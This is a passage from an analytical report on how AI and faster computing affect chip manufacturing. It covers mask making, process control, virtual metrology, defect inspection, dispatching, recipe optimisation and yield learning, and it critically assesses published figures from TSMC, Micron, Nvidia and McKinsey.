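Inspection and repair take much longer. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, the lithography consultant Harry Levinson calls them the biggest technical bottleneck. Technicians inspect the mask, check whether each suspected defect is real, repair the real ones, and inspect the repairs. Glen Scheid, an operations manager at the memory maker Micron, adds that EUV masks need extra work before writing begins. The mask maker has to map every flaw in the blank plate so that the pattern can avoid those that can't be repaired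 later.

Some masks fail and have to be made again. The 2020 survey reported a yield of 91% for EUV masks, so about one in eleven failed. If a chip needs 20 EUV masks and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed at the first attempt is about 15%. Each replacement could take another 12 days, more than the 3 to 7 days saved on the calculation, though the factory might not need that mask yet.

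Christopher Progler, chief technology officer of the mask maker Photronics, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that delivery time has become a bigger problem than cost for many mask customers. But industry experts surveyed by the eBeam Initiative (2025) ranked OPC and ILT third among priorities for leading-edge investment in 2026, with mask writing first and inspection and repair second.

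### Better masks and quicker corrections

Counting only the days saved on the calculation may understate cuLitho's value, because a foundry can use the same computing power to make better masks. The IMEC experiment is the best evidence for this. A wafer is never perfectly flat or in focus, so a useful mask has to print well when the focus is slightly off. The GPU version corrected the mask for the average edge error at three focus settings, but if the error in perfect focus exceeded a set tolerance, it corrected that error first. The researchers considered this calculation too computationally demanding to run on CPUs.

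The researchers then printed wafers with both kinds of mask. In perfect focus the results were about equally good. When the focus was 45 nanometres off, some lines from the CPU masks pinched or broke, while those from the GPU masks stayed intact. The usable range of focus grew 35%, from 59 to 80 nanometres, and the average error in printed widths over that range fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres. These figures come from measurements of about 1.5 million printed features, although Nvidia and IMEC had an interest in the result. The patterns from the GPU masks tolerate more variation, which should help yield, but the researchers measured patterns in the resist and did not build working chips.

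ILT could also save factory time by reducing the number of masks. When one exposure can't print a dense layer, the factory splits the pattern over two or more masks and prints them in turn. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Germain Fenger of Synopsys says that with ILT, one mask is sometimes enough. If a wafer with 89 mask layers spends four months in the factory, each layer takes about 1.3 days on average. Removing five masks would then save nearly a week, about as much as halving a two-week calculation, and the saving would recur with every batch.

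Curved masks have spread more slowly than the industry predicted. Most experts in the 2020 survey expected them to be pervasive in leading-edge production by 2023. Scheid says volumes are still fairly low and that manufacturers use curves mainly on the most difficult patterns. According to Fenger, mask shops don't yet agree on how to decide whether a curved mask is good enough. Faster computing removes one obstacle to using curved masks, but inspection and measurement methods also have to improve.

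Faster calculation also helps when a pattern prints badly. Nvidia points out that many changes to a manufacturing process require new OPC, which can delay the development of a new node. Suppose engineers find a fault on a test wafer and need 14 days to recalculate a mask, 12 to make it, and 34 to process and measure new wafers. Cutting the calculation time by 20 to 50% would shorten that 60-day round by 5 to 12%. If a new process needed ten such rounds in a row, it would be ready four to ten weeks earlier.

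The benefit is greater if the factory has kept wafers that are ready for the faulty layer. If printing and measuring them takes only four days, the round lasts 30 days and the same cut shortens it by 9 to 23%. However, many process problems come from stray particles or from steps such as etching. Engineers can often fix these without a new mask, in which case faster lithography software saves no time.

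## AI in process control, inspection and process development

Once the masks are made, factories also use AI to keep machines on target, find defects, decide which wafers a machine should process next, and choose settings for new process steps. These jobs affect the wafers directly, so a small improvement can recur at hundreds of steps. The published gains are usually a few per cent, much smaller than those for design software or mask calculation. Many announcements include no figure.

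### Run-to-run control

The machines in a chip factory drift as parts wear and conditions inside them change. A machine that deposits a film 100 nanometres thick today may deposit 97 nanometres next week with the same settings. Run-to-run control cancels this drift by adjusting the settings for a step, called its recipe, between runs.

The usual method is older than modern AI. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, describe a machine with a simple equation:

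$$Y_t = \beta u_t + a_t$$

$Y_t$ is the result of run $t$, such as film thickness. $u_t$ is the setting, such as deposition time, $\beta$ is how strongly the setting affects the result, and $a_t$ is an offset that drifts. The controller has an estimate $b$ of $\beta$. After each run it updates its estimate of the offset, $\hat{a}$, and then calculates the setting that should hit the target $T$:

$$\hat{a}_{t+1} = \omega\,(Y_t - b u_t) + (1-\omega)\,\hat{a}_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = \frac{T - \hat{a}_{t+1}}{b}$$

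The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest measurement counts relative to earlier ones. Suppose the target film thickness is 100 nanometres, the machine deposits 2 nanometres a second, and $\omega$ is 0.4. The machine has been running for 50 seconds per wafer, but the film now comes out at 97 nanometres. The controller lowers its estimate of the offset from 0 to −1.2 and sets the next run to 50.6 seconds, which gives 98.2 nanometres. The run after that gives 98.9. With a higher $\omega$, the controller would correct the error faster but also react more to random measurement errors.

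The rule needs a measurement after each run, and factories often get one late or not at all. Suppose the film becomes thinner by $\delta$ nanometres with every wafer, and each measurement arrives $f$ wafers late. If $b$ is correct, the equations give a steady error of

$$\text{error} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{\omega} + f\right)$$

With a drift of 0.1 nanometres per wafer and no measurement delay, the film stays 0.25 nanometres off target. If a full batch of 25 wafers goes through before the measurement arrives, the error is 2.75 nanometres, 11 times as large. Delay is more dangerous when $b$ is wrong, because the controller can keep correcting an error it has already corrected, and the results may swing further and further from the target.

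### Predicting measurements with AI

Measuring every wafer immediately could shorten the delay. However, *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) reports that factories often can't measure every wafer or every step because measuring machines are expensive and slow.

Virtual metrology predicts the results for wafers that the factory does not measure. It uses the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and other signals that the process machine already records. A machine-learning model learns from measured wafers how those signals relate to the result. According to *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (2021), a run-to-run controller can use the prediction in place of the measured result $Y_t$, so the factory needs fewer physical measurements and wafers spend less time being processed.

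The prediction has to be accurate, though, because the controller acts on it. If the model predicts films 1 nanometre thicker than they are, the controller will make every film 1 nanometre too thin. The model can also go out of date, since maintenance or wear changes how the signals relate to the result.

*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of keeping such a model current. The researchers, some of whom work at Samsung, used two sets of production data from an etch process to predict a critical dimension, the width of a feature on the wafer. Their system, GRAPE, predicts the width by adding three numbers. The first comes from a fixed linear model trained on early wafers. The second corrects for signals whose relationship to the width has changed. The third comes largely from running averages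 of recent errors, kept separately for each machine and for each processing chamber.

The researchers trained the model on the earliest 25% of the wafers, used the next 15% for tuning and a first test, and kept the latest 60% for a blind test. They scored the predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value. Perfect predictions score 1. Always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

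| Method | Blind test, 899-wafer dataset | Blind test, 5,798-wafer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| Best earlier method that updates itself | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| GRAPE without machine and chamber averages | −0.44 | −0.59 |
| GRAPE | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The fixed model was worse than having no model on both datasets, so updating is essential. Most of the benefit of updating came from the running averages, which work much like the update rule in run-to-run control.

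The $R^2$ of 0.96 in the blind test makes GRAPE look more accurate than it was. GRAPE scored only 0.19 in the earlier test on the same dataset, even though its typical error was smaller then and grew by 27% in the blind test. The score rose because the true widths varied far more in the blind period, which included an abrupt jump. A system that follows a jump gets a high $R^2$ even if it predicts the small differences between neighbouring wafers poorly. On the larger dataset, the change was more gradual and GRAPE explained only about a fifth of the variation.

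The test was also easier than real use because GRAPE received the true measurement after each prediction and updated itself. Factories use virtual metrology because they don't measure every wafer, so in practice GRAPE would get corrections less often.

Choi and colleagues measured prediction error, not yield or calendar time. Better control should raise yield if wafers were missing the target by enough to ruin chips. Skipping measurements could also shorten cycle time. If a wafer stopped for measurement 50 times during its four months in the factory and each stop took three hours, skipping half the stops would save about three days.

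### Inspection and defect classification

Inspection machines photograph wafers between steps to look for scratches, particles and faulty patterns. Software marks suspicious places, and someone then has to decide whether each is a real defect and what kind it is. Knowing the kind helps engineers find the cause. A long scratch, for example, suggests that something touched the wafer.

Neural networks now do much of this sorting. *Smart manufacturing at Micron* (Combe, 2025) describes how the memory maker uses them. Micron takes 30 to 40 pictures of each wafer, and people who look at such pictures all day miss defects. Its system searches for patterns such as tiny holes near the wafer's edge, broken lines that indicate scratches, and patches of colour that indicate bubbles in a film. It raises some alerts within seconds of imaging and finds other defects in another scan minutes later. A separate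 classifier sorts millions of defects a year by type.

A faulty machine keeps damaging wafers until someone stops it. Suppose a machine that processes 20 wafers an hour starts to scratch them. It will scratch 960 wafers if engineers learn of the fault after two days, but only three or four if an alert reaches them in ten minutes. The factory has to replace ruined wafers by starting new ones from the beginning, so an early alert can prevent part of an order from arriving months late.

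Combe reports that the system is far more accurate than engineers but gives no accuracy figure. Judging its accuracy would require at least two figures, the share of real defects that it catches and the share of good places that it wrongly marks. If 1,000 of a million pictures showed a serious defect, a system that caught 95% of them and wrongly marked 1% of the other pictures would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. It would classify about 99% of all pictures correctly, but more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false, so engineers would still have a lot of checking to do.

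Micron reports that it halved product scrap, which is the nearest thing to a measured benefit. But that figure covers all of the company's AI between 2016 and 2025, including uses other than inspection.

Finding the cause of a defect also takes longer than finding the defect. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* describes how this job has grown. At 40 nanometres and above, a batch typically went through 200 to 500 steps, and engineers could often trace a problem by comparing a few measurements. At 16 nanometres and below, a batch may go through 1,000 to 2,000 steps, each affecting others, and produce 300 to 800 gigabytes of data if the factory keeps everything. Factories used to keep only samples or summaries, which sometimes left out the evidence engineers needed. AI can search far more of this data than a person can, but when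 it finds a correlation between a machine and a defect, engineers usually have to change something and process more wafers to confirm that the machine is the cause.

### Deciding which wafers go next

When a machine becomes free, the factory has to choose which waiting batch to process next, a decision called dispatching. Simple rules, such as choosing the batch that has waited longest or the one with the earliest due date, can work poorly. For example, if the longest-waiting batch goes next to a crowded lithography area and another goes next to an idle etching machine, processing the second batch first keeps more of the factory busy.

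Calculating the best schedule for a whole factory is impractical. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, point out that a schedule that took hours to compute would be out of date within minutes, because machines break down and processing times vary. Reinforcement learning avoids this delay by training a neural network in advance on a simulated factory. In use, the network only scores the waiting batches and picks one.

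The hard part of training is working out which choices were good. A choice affects the factory's output only after wafers have passed through many more machines, by which time the network has made thousands of other choices. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, from STMicroelectronics and the Politecnico di Milano, handles this with two rewards. An immediate reward penalises long processing times, idle machines and waits that could let a wafer corrode. A delayed reward tracks how many steps the whole factory completes and how busy its machines are. A separate filter blocks any choice that would break a hard rule. In simulations of realistic factory conditions, the trained networks consistently improved throughput and machine use.

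Stöckermann and colleagues, several of whom work at the chipmaker Infineon, used a different method called an evolution strategy. They made random changes to a network's weights, ran each version through a simulated factory, and moved the weights towards those of the best performers. They gave each version one score for the whole simulation, so they didn't have to work out how much each choice had contributed.

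The tests used three simulated factories. Minifab is a model small enough for teaching, with five machines. SMT2020 is a public model with over a thousand machines and ten products. The third simulation used data from a real factory about the same size as SMT2020, but with more than ten times as many products. The real factory also had rules about which machines in a group could do which operations, while SMT2020 treats the machines in a group as identical.

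| Simulated factory | Improvement in lateness | Improvement in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Minifab and SMT2020 | 10% or more | under 10% |
| Model of a real factory | up to 4% | up to 1% |

The gains were smaller on the realistic model partly because the AI was compared with better dispatching rules. Experts at the real factory had already tuned its rules for each group of machines, and these were the hardest to beat. Studies that use simple models and simple rules are therefore likely to overstate how much AI can improve a well-run factory.

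In the earlier example of a 60,000-wafer order from a factory that produces 30,000 a month, 1% more throughput would bring the last wafers forward by about 14 hours. A 4% cut in lateness would shorten a ten-day delay to 9.6 days. The 1% and 4% are the best results from simulation, so a working factory might gain less.

### Choosing a recipe for a new step

Control and scheduling improve steps that already work. For a new step, engineers first have to find a recipe that works, and each attempt uses wafers and machine time. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (*Nature*, 2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines, turned this search into a competition between people and algorithms.

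The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Real experiments would have been expensive, and variation between wafers would have made players hard to compare, so everyone used the same simulator. A player chose a recipe, which is a set of values for settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. The simulator returned six measurements of the hole and the material around it, and a picture of the hole's cross-section. To win, a player had to bring all six measurements within target at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

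Three senior and three junior process engineers played. They chose recipes using their knowledge of plasma, usually tried about four per batch, and almost always changed only one or two settings at a time. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to get the last measurements right without spoiling others. Senior engineers made the same progress as junior ones at about half the cost. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

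The researchers also tested three algorithms for Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the next recipe, and updates the model with the new result. One of the three used a model called a Gaussian process, which predicts how far an untried recipe $x$ will be from the target, $\mu(x)$, and how uncertain that prediction is, $\sigma(x)$. It then chooses the recipe with the lowest value of

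$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the algorithm favours the unknown. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1. A recipe with a predicted distance of 10 and an uncertainty of 1 gets a value of 9, while one with a predicted distance of 12 and an uncertainty of 5 gets 7. The algorithm tries the second because it has a better chance of turning out to be very good.

Working alone, the algorithms beat the best engineer's cost in only 13 of 300 runs, with 100 runs for each algorithm. The researchers let one of the unsuccessful runs continue, and it reached the target only after the cost had risen to $739,000.

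The researchers then gave the algorithms the expert's results up to one of five handover points, from A (the earliest) to E, and let them finish the job. The expert also limited the range of each setting.

| Algorithm's statistical model | Runs cheaper than the expert, working alone | Runs cheaper than the expert, handover at A |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
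| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

The earliest handover was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. The best handover was at point C, in the middle, where the Gaussian process finished at a median total cost of $52,000, including the expert's share. The expert working alone spent twice as much. Later handovers cost more because the expert was spending money on attempts that the algorithm would have chosen better.

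People did better early because they knew some physics and chemistry. The algorithms had no prior information about plasma and began with 32 random recipes, which cost at least $33,000 before they could use any results to choose a recipe. Applying the expert's limits on the settings was enough to raise a random recipe's odds of success about 90-fold. General knowledge helped less near the target. Many settings affected all six measurements at once, and the algorithms could change these settings together, while the engineers preferred changes they could explain.

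Halving the cost would not have halved the calendar time, because the algorithms tested only one recipe per batch. If the expert tested four recipes in every batch, each batch cost $5,000, and $105,000 paid for 21 batches. With a handover after six batches, at $30,000, the remaining $22,000 would pay for 11 single-recipe batches, for a total of 17. The project would then finish only 19% sooner, assuming each batch took about the same time. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once could save more time, though probably at a higher cost.

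The experiment covered one step in a simulator, where the machine did not drift. Its conclusion about the early stage may also be out of date. Kanarik and colleagues expected algorithms with some prior knowledge of the process to take over sooner. Today's language models have learned much of the published science of plasma etching, so they might make sensible early choices that the 2023 algorithms could not. But they would lack the unpublished experience of equipment makers and chip factories, and would still need wafers to test their recipes.

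### Other gains in process development

TSMC uses Nvidia's cuEST software to simulate the chemistry of possible new materials. Nvidia reported in 2026 that the software makes these simulations 50 times faster on average, so a calculation that took a week would finish in under three and a half hours. This lets chemists consider many more materials, but someone still has to make the promising ones, test them on wafers, and manufacture them in quantity.

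These later stages can take years. At an industry panel that McKinsey covered in 2026, Suresh Rajaraman of the materials supplier EMD Electronics said a material had sometimes taken ten years to go from early development to high-volume manufacturing. If simulation took up one of those ten years, making it 50 times faster would save nearly a year. That could help a future process node, but not a chip on a node whose materials are already fixed. EMD also uses AI to predict how materials will behave in a factory and to plan how to scale up production, but Rajaraman gave no figure for the time saved.

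Before a factory adopts a new or altered process, a review board examines the recipe and its performance on several batches of wafers, which traditionally takes nine to 12 months. McKinsey estimates that generative AI can cut this time by up to 20%, or about two months, by using earlier changes to suggest how many batches to test and which measurements matter most. This would save more time than any other factory gain described so far, but it is an upper limit, and a factory that tests fewer batches takes some risk of approving a process with a hidden fault.

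### What TSMC has reported

Nvidia's June 2026 announcement describes more uses of AI inside TSMC's factories than any other public account, and it quotes TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei. It gives numbers only for lithography and chemistry simulation.

| Use at TSMC | Reported result | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| Computational lithography | Better cost effectiveness or cycle time | 20 to 50% |
| Chemistry simulation | Faster simulation | 50 times on average |
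| Process control | Less variation between wafers | none |
| Scheduling | Higher factory productivity | none |
| Defect inspection | Better detection of nanometre-scale defects, less relabelling and retraining | none |
| Virtual model of a factory | Faster planning of machine layouts | none |

The process-control software analyses hundreds of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps and selects those for machine-learning models to use. Nvidia calls the resulting reduction in variation "significant", which might mean anything from slightly better uniformity to a large gain in yield. Both results with numbers are for calculations, which are easy to time on two kinds of computer. Productivity and variation are harder to measure because they depend on everything else happening in the factory.

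Five months earlier, Wei had given a rough figure in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Asked whether demand for AI was real, he answered partly from TSMC's own experience and said that AI had improved productivity in its factories by perhaps "1% or 2%". The remark was informal, and Wei did not define productivity or give a period. Still, he heads the largest foundry and had a strong incentive to make AI sound useful, and his figure is close to the 1% that Stöckermann and colleagues found in simulation.

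A gain of 1 or 2% can be worth a lot of money to a company of TSMC's size. Wei described it as free and linked it to the company's healthy gross margin. But it would hardly change when a customer received its chips.

### The source of the 3 to 5% figure

Wang cites McKinsey's August 2026 article on factory operations for the 3 to 5% gain in equipment throughput. The figure covers the combined use of generative AI to check machines after a breakdown, help technicians search manuals, track materials, and review process changes. McKinsey doesn't name the factories or explain how the gain was measured. Wang rightly warns in a note on the source that the figure is not evidence of a gain in a whole factory's throughput.

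The figure is plausible for individual machines. McKinsey also reports that AI can cut downtime by 30% on average, by checking automatically whether a repaired machine is ready to work again. If a machine is down for a fraction $d$ of the time, a 30% cut in downtime raises its output by

$$\frac{0.3\,d}{1-d}$$

This comes to 3% for a machine that is down 9% of the time and 5% for one that is down 14%. Faster repairs could therefore account for the whole range.

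Combe reports a similar number for Micron, where the availability of manufacturing machines improved by 4%. Micron places microphones near pumps and robot parts, records their normal sound for several weeks, and looks for new frequencies that suggest a worn part. It also uses thermal cameras to find overheating components. Both methods let technicians repair a machine before it fails.

McKinsey also reports that on a large factory construction project in North America, AI that generated and compared schedules cut the timeline by two months, or 10%. This would get chips sooner to customers waiting for new capacity, provided the machines and trained staff are ready when the building is.

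### Micron's figures on new products

The most useful factory figure for judging AI's effect on delivery would be how long a new product takes to reach mature yield, the stage at which yield has levelled off. Micron comes closest to publishing this figure. Combe writes that the company's latest products reached mature yields faster than earlier generations, but does not say how much faster.

SEMICON Taiwan's *Micron's AI Transformation Journey*, a conference talk summary, likewise credits AI with bringing new products to market sooner. Combe puts the reduction in time to market at 50%. Koen de Backer, who runs smart manufacturing at Micron, says the company can now launch products twice as fast.

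Micron's halving of time to market would be the largest calendar saving any chipmaker has reported if AI had caused all of it, but Combe, who manages marketing campaigns for the company, does not say how Micron separated the effect of AI from other causes. The figure comes from internal data covering 2016 to 2025. A halving over nine years is a reduction of about 7% a year, and Micron also changed its machines, processes and products over that time. Time to market can include design, testing and customer approval as well as manufacturing, and Micron uses AI in research and development too.

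### Why factory gains are hard to establish

Chipmakers publish little because their factory data are valuable to competitors. Recipes can take years to develop, and a customer who knew the yield of a process could work out what a chip costs to make and bargain for a lower price. Even researchers who work with chipmakers have to hide much of what they use. Choi and colleagues released processed data without sensor names and kept the original signals secret. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes rescaling data and withholding the actual recipe settings as common practice in this field. Outsiders can check whether one algorithm predicts better than another, but not how many chips or days the improvement would save.

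When a company does publish a before-and-after comparison, it rarely shows how much AI contributed. Yield on a new process normally rises as engineers find and fix problems. Suppose yield rises from 60% to 75% in the six months after a factory installs an AI inspection system. If the previous product's yield rose from 60% to 72% over the same length of time without the system, then AI added at most three percentage points, and even that gain may have come from the new product being easier to make. Companies also tend to install AI along with new sensors, better data systems and more engineers, any of which could raise yield on its own.

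Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a factory's weekly output varies by 3% (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to AI, and managers want to compare weeks with an AI scheduler to weeks without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of weeks they need under each condition is roughly

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

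where $\sigma$ is the weekly variation and $\Delta$ is the true gain. A 5% gain would take about six weeks with the scheduler and six without. A 1% gain would take 141 weeks of each, or more than five years in total. By then the factory would be making different products on different machines. A real test would be harder still, because wafers stay in the factory for months, so choices made under one scheduler affect output under the other.

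The effect of AI is easier to test in process control and inspection. A factory can split a batch of 25 wafers, send 13 through a chamber with the AI controller and 12 through a similar chamber without it, and compare the yields. If it repeats this over many batches and swaps the chambers halfway through, most other causes of a difference in yield cancel out. Factories already split batches to compare recipes, so they could measure the effect of AI on yield without much extra work, and some have probably done so privately.

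## How factories learn to make a new chip well

On a new manufacturing process, most of the first chips may be faulty, and engineers may need many months to find and remove the causes, a process called yield learning. AI could help them learn more from each batch of wafers or get results sooner. No chipmaker has yet published data that separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster yield learning.

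### Why large chips suffer most

Factories track their progress by defect density, or $D_0$, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. If defects land on the wafer at random, a chip of area $A$ has an average of $A D_0$ of them. The yield is the probability that a chip has none:

$$Y = e^{-A D_0}$$

This is a Poisson model, like the earlier one for the chance that a design has no serious bugs. Because chip area is in the exponent, a defect density that ruins few small chips can ruin nearly all large ones.

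| Chip area | Yield at $D_0$ = 0.4 | Yield at $D_0$ = 0.2 | Yield at $D_0$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square centimetre | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| 4 square centimetres | 20% | 45% | 67% |
| 8 square centimetres | 4% | 20% | 45% |

The dies in the biggest AI processors are about 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 dies of that size, or about 640 dies of 1 square centimetre. Cutting $D_0$ from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the number of good large dies per wafer from about 3 to 29, but the number of good small ones only from about 430 to 580. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, a Tom's Hardware article on TSMC's 2026 technology symposium, reports that TSMC expects shipments of dies over 5 square centimetres to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026.

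The formula is too pessimistic for large chips, because real defects tend to cluster. Some chips get several and others get none. A common correction is

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{A D_0}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means more clustering. With $\alpha$ at 2, an 8-square-centimetre chip yields 15% at a $D_0$ of 0.4 and 51% at 0.1. Designers also include spare circuits, so that a chip with a faulty core can still go on sale with that core switched off. If a chip could survive any single defect, the Poisson model would give yields of 17% and 81%. Another option is to build a processor from several smaller dies, as AMD does with the MI455X, and package only the good ones.

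Defect density also leaves out some losses. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) distinguish die yield from line yield. Die yield is the share of chips on finished wafers that pass their tests, and line yield is the share of wafers that make it through the factory. A factory can raise its die yield by scrapping doubtful wafers early, but this lowers its line yield. A company that announces a yield without saying which kind is therefore omitting important information.

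### A model of learning cycles

Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, a 2011 review of how industries learn, divide a learning cycle into planning an experiment, setting it up, running it and analysing the results. The simplest model of yield learning assumes that every cycle removes the same fraction $f$ of the remaining defects:

$$D_n = D_{\text{start}}\,(1-f)^n, \qquad t = c\,\frac{\ln(D_{\text{start}}/D_{\text{target}})}{-\ln(1-f)}$$

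$D_n$ is the defect density after $n$ cycles, $c$ is the length of a cycle in days, and $t$ is the total time to reach the target. The constant fraction has some support. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) cites an earlier model of waste reduction in which each halving of waste takes roughly the same effort.

The table below applies the model to a fall in $D_0$ from 0.4 to 0.1, using illustrative values of $f$. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives the cycle lengths, which are the typical time for making a 2-nanometre wafer and the time Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, is targeting.

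| Cut in $D_0$ per cycle | Cycles needed | Time at 120 days per cycle | Time at 50 days per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8 | 580 days | 240 days |
| 40% | 2.7 | 325 days | 135 days |

AI could increase how much engineers learn in each cycle or shorten the cycle. Engineers learn more when they fix more causes of defects in one cycle. If one fault produces 25% of the defects and another produces 15%, fixing only the larger removes 25% of defects (the first row of the table), and fixing both removes 40% (the second row). AI that searches factory data for the causes of defects, or suggests better recipes to test, would increase how much engineers learn per cycle.

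Shortening the cycle has a larger effect in this example. A factory that kept its 120-day cycle would have to halve $D_0$ in each cycle to keep up with one that cut it by 25% every 50 days. But AI has so far offered only small reductions in the time wafers spend in the factory. In the earlier virtual metrology example, skipping half the measurement stops saved about three days per wafer, or about two weeks over 4.8 cycles. AI might save more time between runs. If engineers need two weeks on top of the 120 days to analyse each set of results and plan the next change, cutting this to one day would save about two months over the same 4.8 cycles.

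A factory also reaches its target sooner if it starts with fewer defects. If each cycle cuts defects by 25%, starting at 0.3 instead of 0.4 saves one full cycle, or 120 days. Better simulation before the first wafers, or masks that tolerate more variation in focus, could reduce the starting defects even if the factory learned no faster.

### Overlapping batches and partial runs

The model is too simple because it leaves out the new batches a factory starts during the 120 days it waits for a result. Bohn and Lapré estimate that one factory could have 50 experiments in progress at a time.

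Suppose four faults each contribute 0.1 to a $D_0$ of 0.4, and each takes two cycles to remove, one to find the cause and one to confirm the repair. Removing three of them one after another would take six cycles, or 720 days. Three teams working at the same time could do it in 240 days. Working in parallel lowers $D_0$ more per cycle, but a repair that goes into the factory today still takes 120 days to give a result.

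Engineers can do only some of this work in parallel, because they may have to fix one fault before they can see the next. At a $D_0$ of 0.4, an 8-square-centimetre chip has more than three fatal defects on average. Removing a quarter of all defects raises its yield only from 4% to 9%, because most of the chips still fail from other defects.

Priority batches, called hot lots, roughly halve the cycle, according to Bohn and Lapré, but they delay other wafers. At 60 days per cycle, the 580 days in the table would fall to about 290.

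Running only part of the process can save far more time. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a chip-slowing fault that engineers have traced to layer 10 of a 30-layer process, where each layer takes two days. The engineers save 18 days by starting with 24 ordinary wafers that have just finished layer 9, instead of with bare silicon. They give 14 wafers the new treatment and 10 the old one. Finishing all the wafers would take another 42 days, plus testing, but if the engineers can measure the effect straight after layer 10, they have an answer within days. The answer is also clearer, because the 20 later layers haven't added variation.

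Such early measurements usually depend on test structures, simple patterns that designers put on the wafer so that engineers can check the electrical properties of a single layer or feature. AI inspection can also help, since a camera can find a defect at layer 10, well before the final test. If half the cycles in the model were ten-day partial runs and the other half took the full 120 days, the average cycle would be 65 days. Going from 0.4 to 0.1 at 25% per cycle would then take about 310 days instead of 580.

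However, a partial run can mislead because the change may interact with a later step. Bohn and Lapré report a similar problem at Bekaert, a maker of steel wire, where results from the central laboratory on average slowed learning in the factories because the laboratory was too unlike a full-scale plant. Chip engineers therefore still check the first complete batches after a change, and they must wait the full wafer cycle time to see faults that appear only in a finished chip.

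### Telling an improvement from noise

Engineers learn nothing from an experiment if normal variation hides the result. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) used detailed yield data from five chip factories to simulate the same controlled experiment in each. In four of the five, the probability of overlooking a 3% yield improvement was above 20%. The factories differed by a factor of four to ten, depending on the measure.

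Engineers often miss real improvements because yield varies so much from wafer to wafer. Suppose the standard deviation is six percentage points and a new recipe raises average yield by three points. Engineers who compare 12 wafers made with the recipe to 12 others will miss the improvement about 77% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation were only three points, they would miss it about 31% of the time.

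Missing one improvement in five would lower the model's cut in defect density from 25% to 20% per cycle. Reaching a $D_0$ of 0.1 would then take 6.2 cycles instead of 4.8, which adds more than five months at 120 days per cycle. The actual delay may be shorter, since large improvements are easier to see than small ones.

Engineers could use more wafers, but Bohn found that such brute-force methods were either expensive or ineffective in noisy factories. Making the wafers more alike may work better, so AI process control could speed up learning by making experiments easier to interpret. TSMC uses AI for this purpose but hasn't published figures for the effect.

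### What sped up learning in earlier factories

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that improvement in chip factories came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs. Most early studies of learning curves had instead treated improvement as the result of experience, so that yield rises as a factory makes more wafers.

Bohn and Lapré describe a chipmaker where the output needed to raise yield by ten percentage points ranged from under 10 units to over 200, in units that disguise the real numbers. If learning depended only on volume, the range should have been much narrower. Reasons for the variation included better systems for running and observing experiments, knowledge from other products, and more resources for experiments at some times than at others.

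Experiments matter so much because nobody fully understands the process. Appleyard and colleagues point out that many steps rest on know-how rather than science, and that a new product often needs unfamiliar machines and an unfamiliar recipe at the same time. They wrote this in 1996, but the number of steps has grown considerably since.

Hatch and Mowery found that companies also lose some of what they learn while developing a process when they move it to a production factory, because that knowledge is specific to the building where they developed it. Companies introduced new processes more successfully when they had a dedicated development facility, when it was close to the production factory, and when both used the same equipment. A new process also slowed learning on older ones, because it took away the engineers who had been improving them. If engineers are the scarce resource, AI that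 did some of their debugging could help the old processes as well as the new one.

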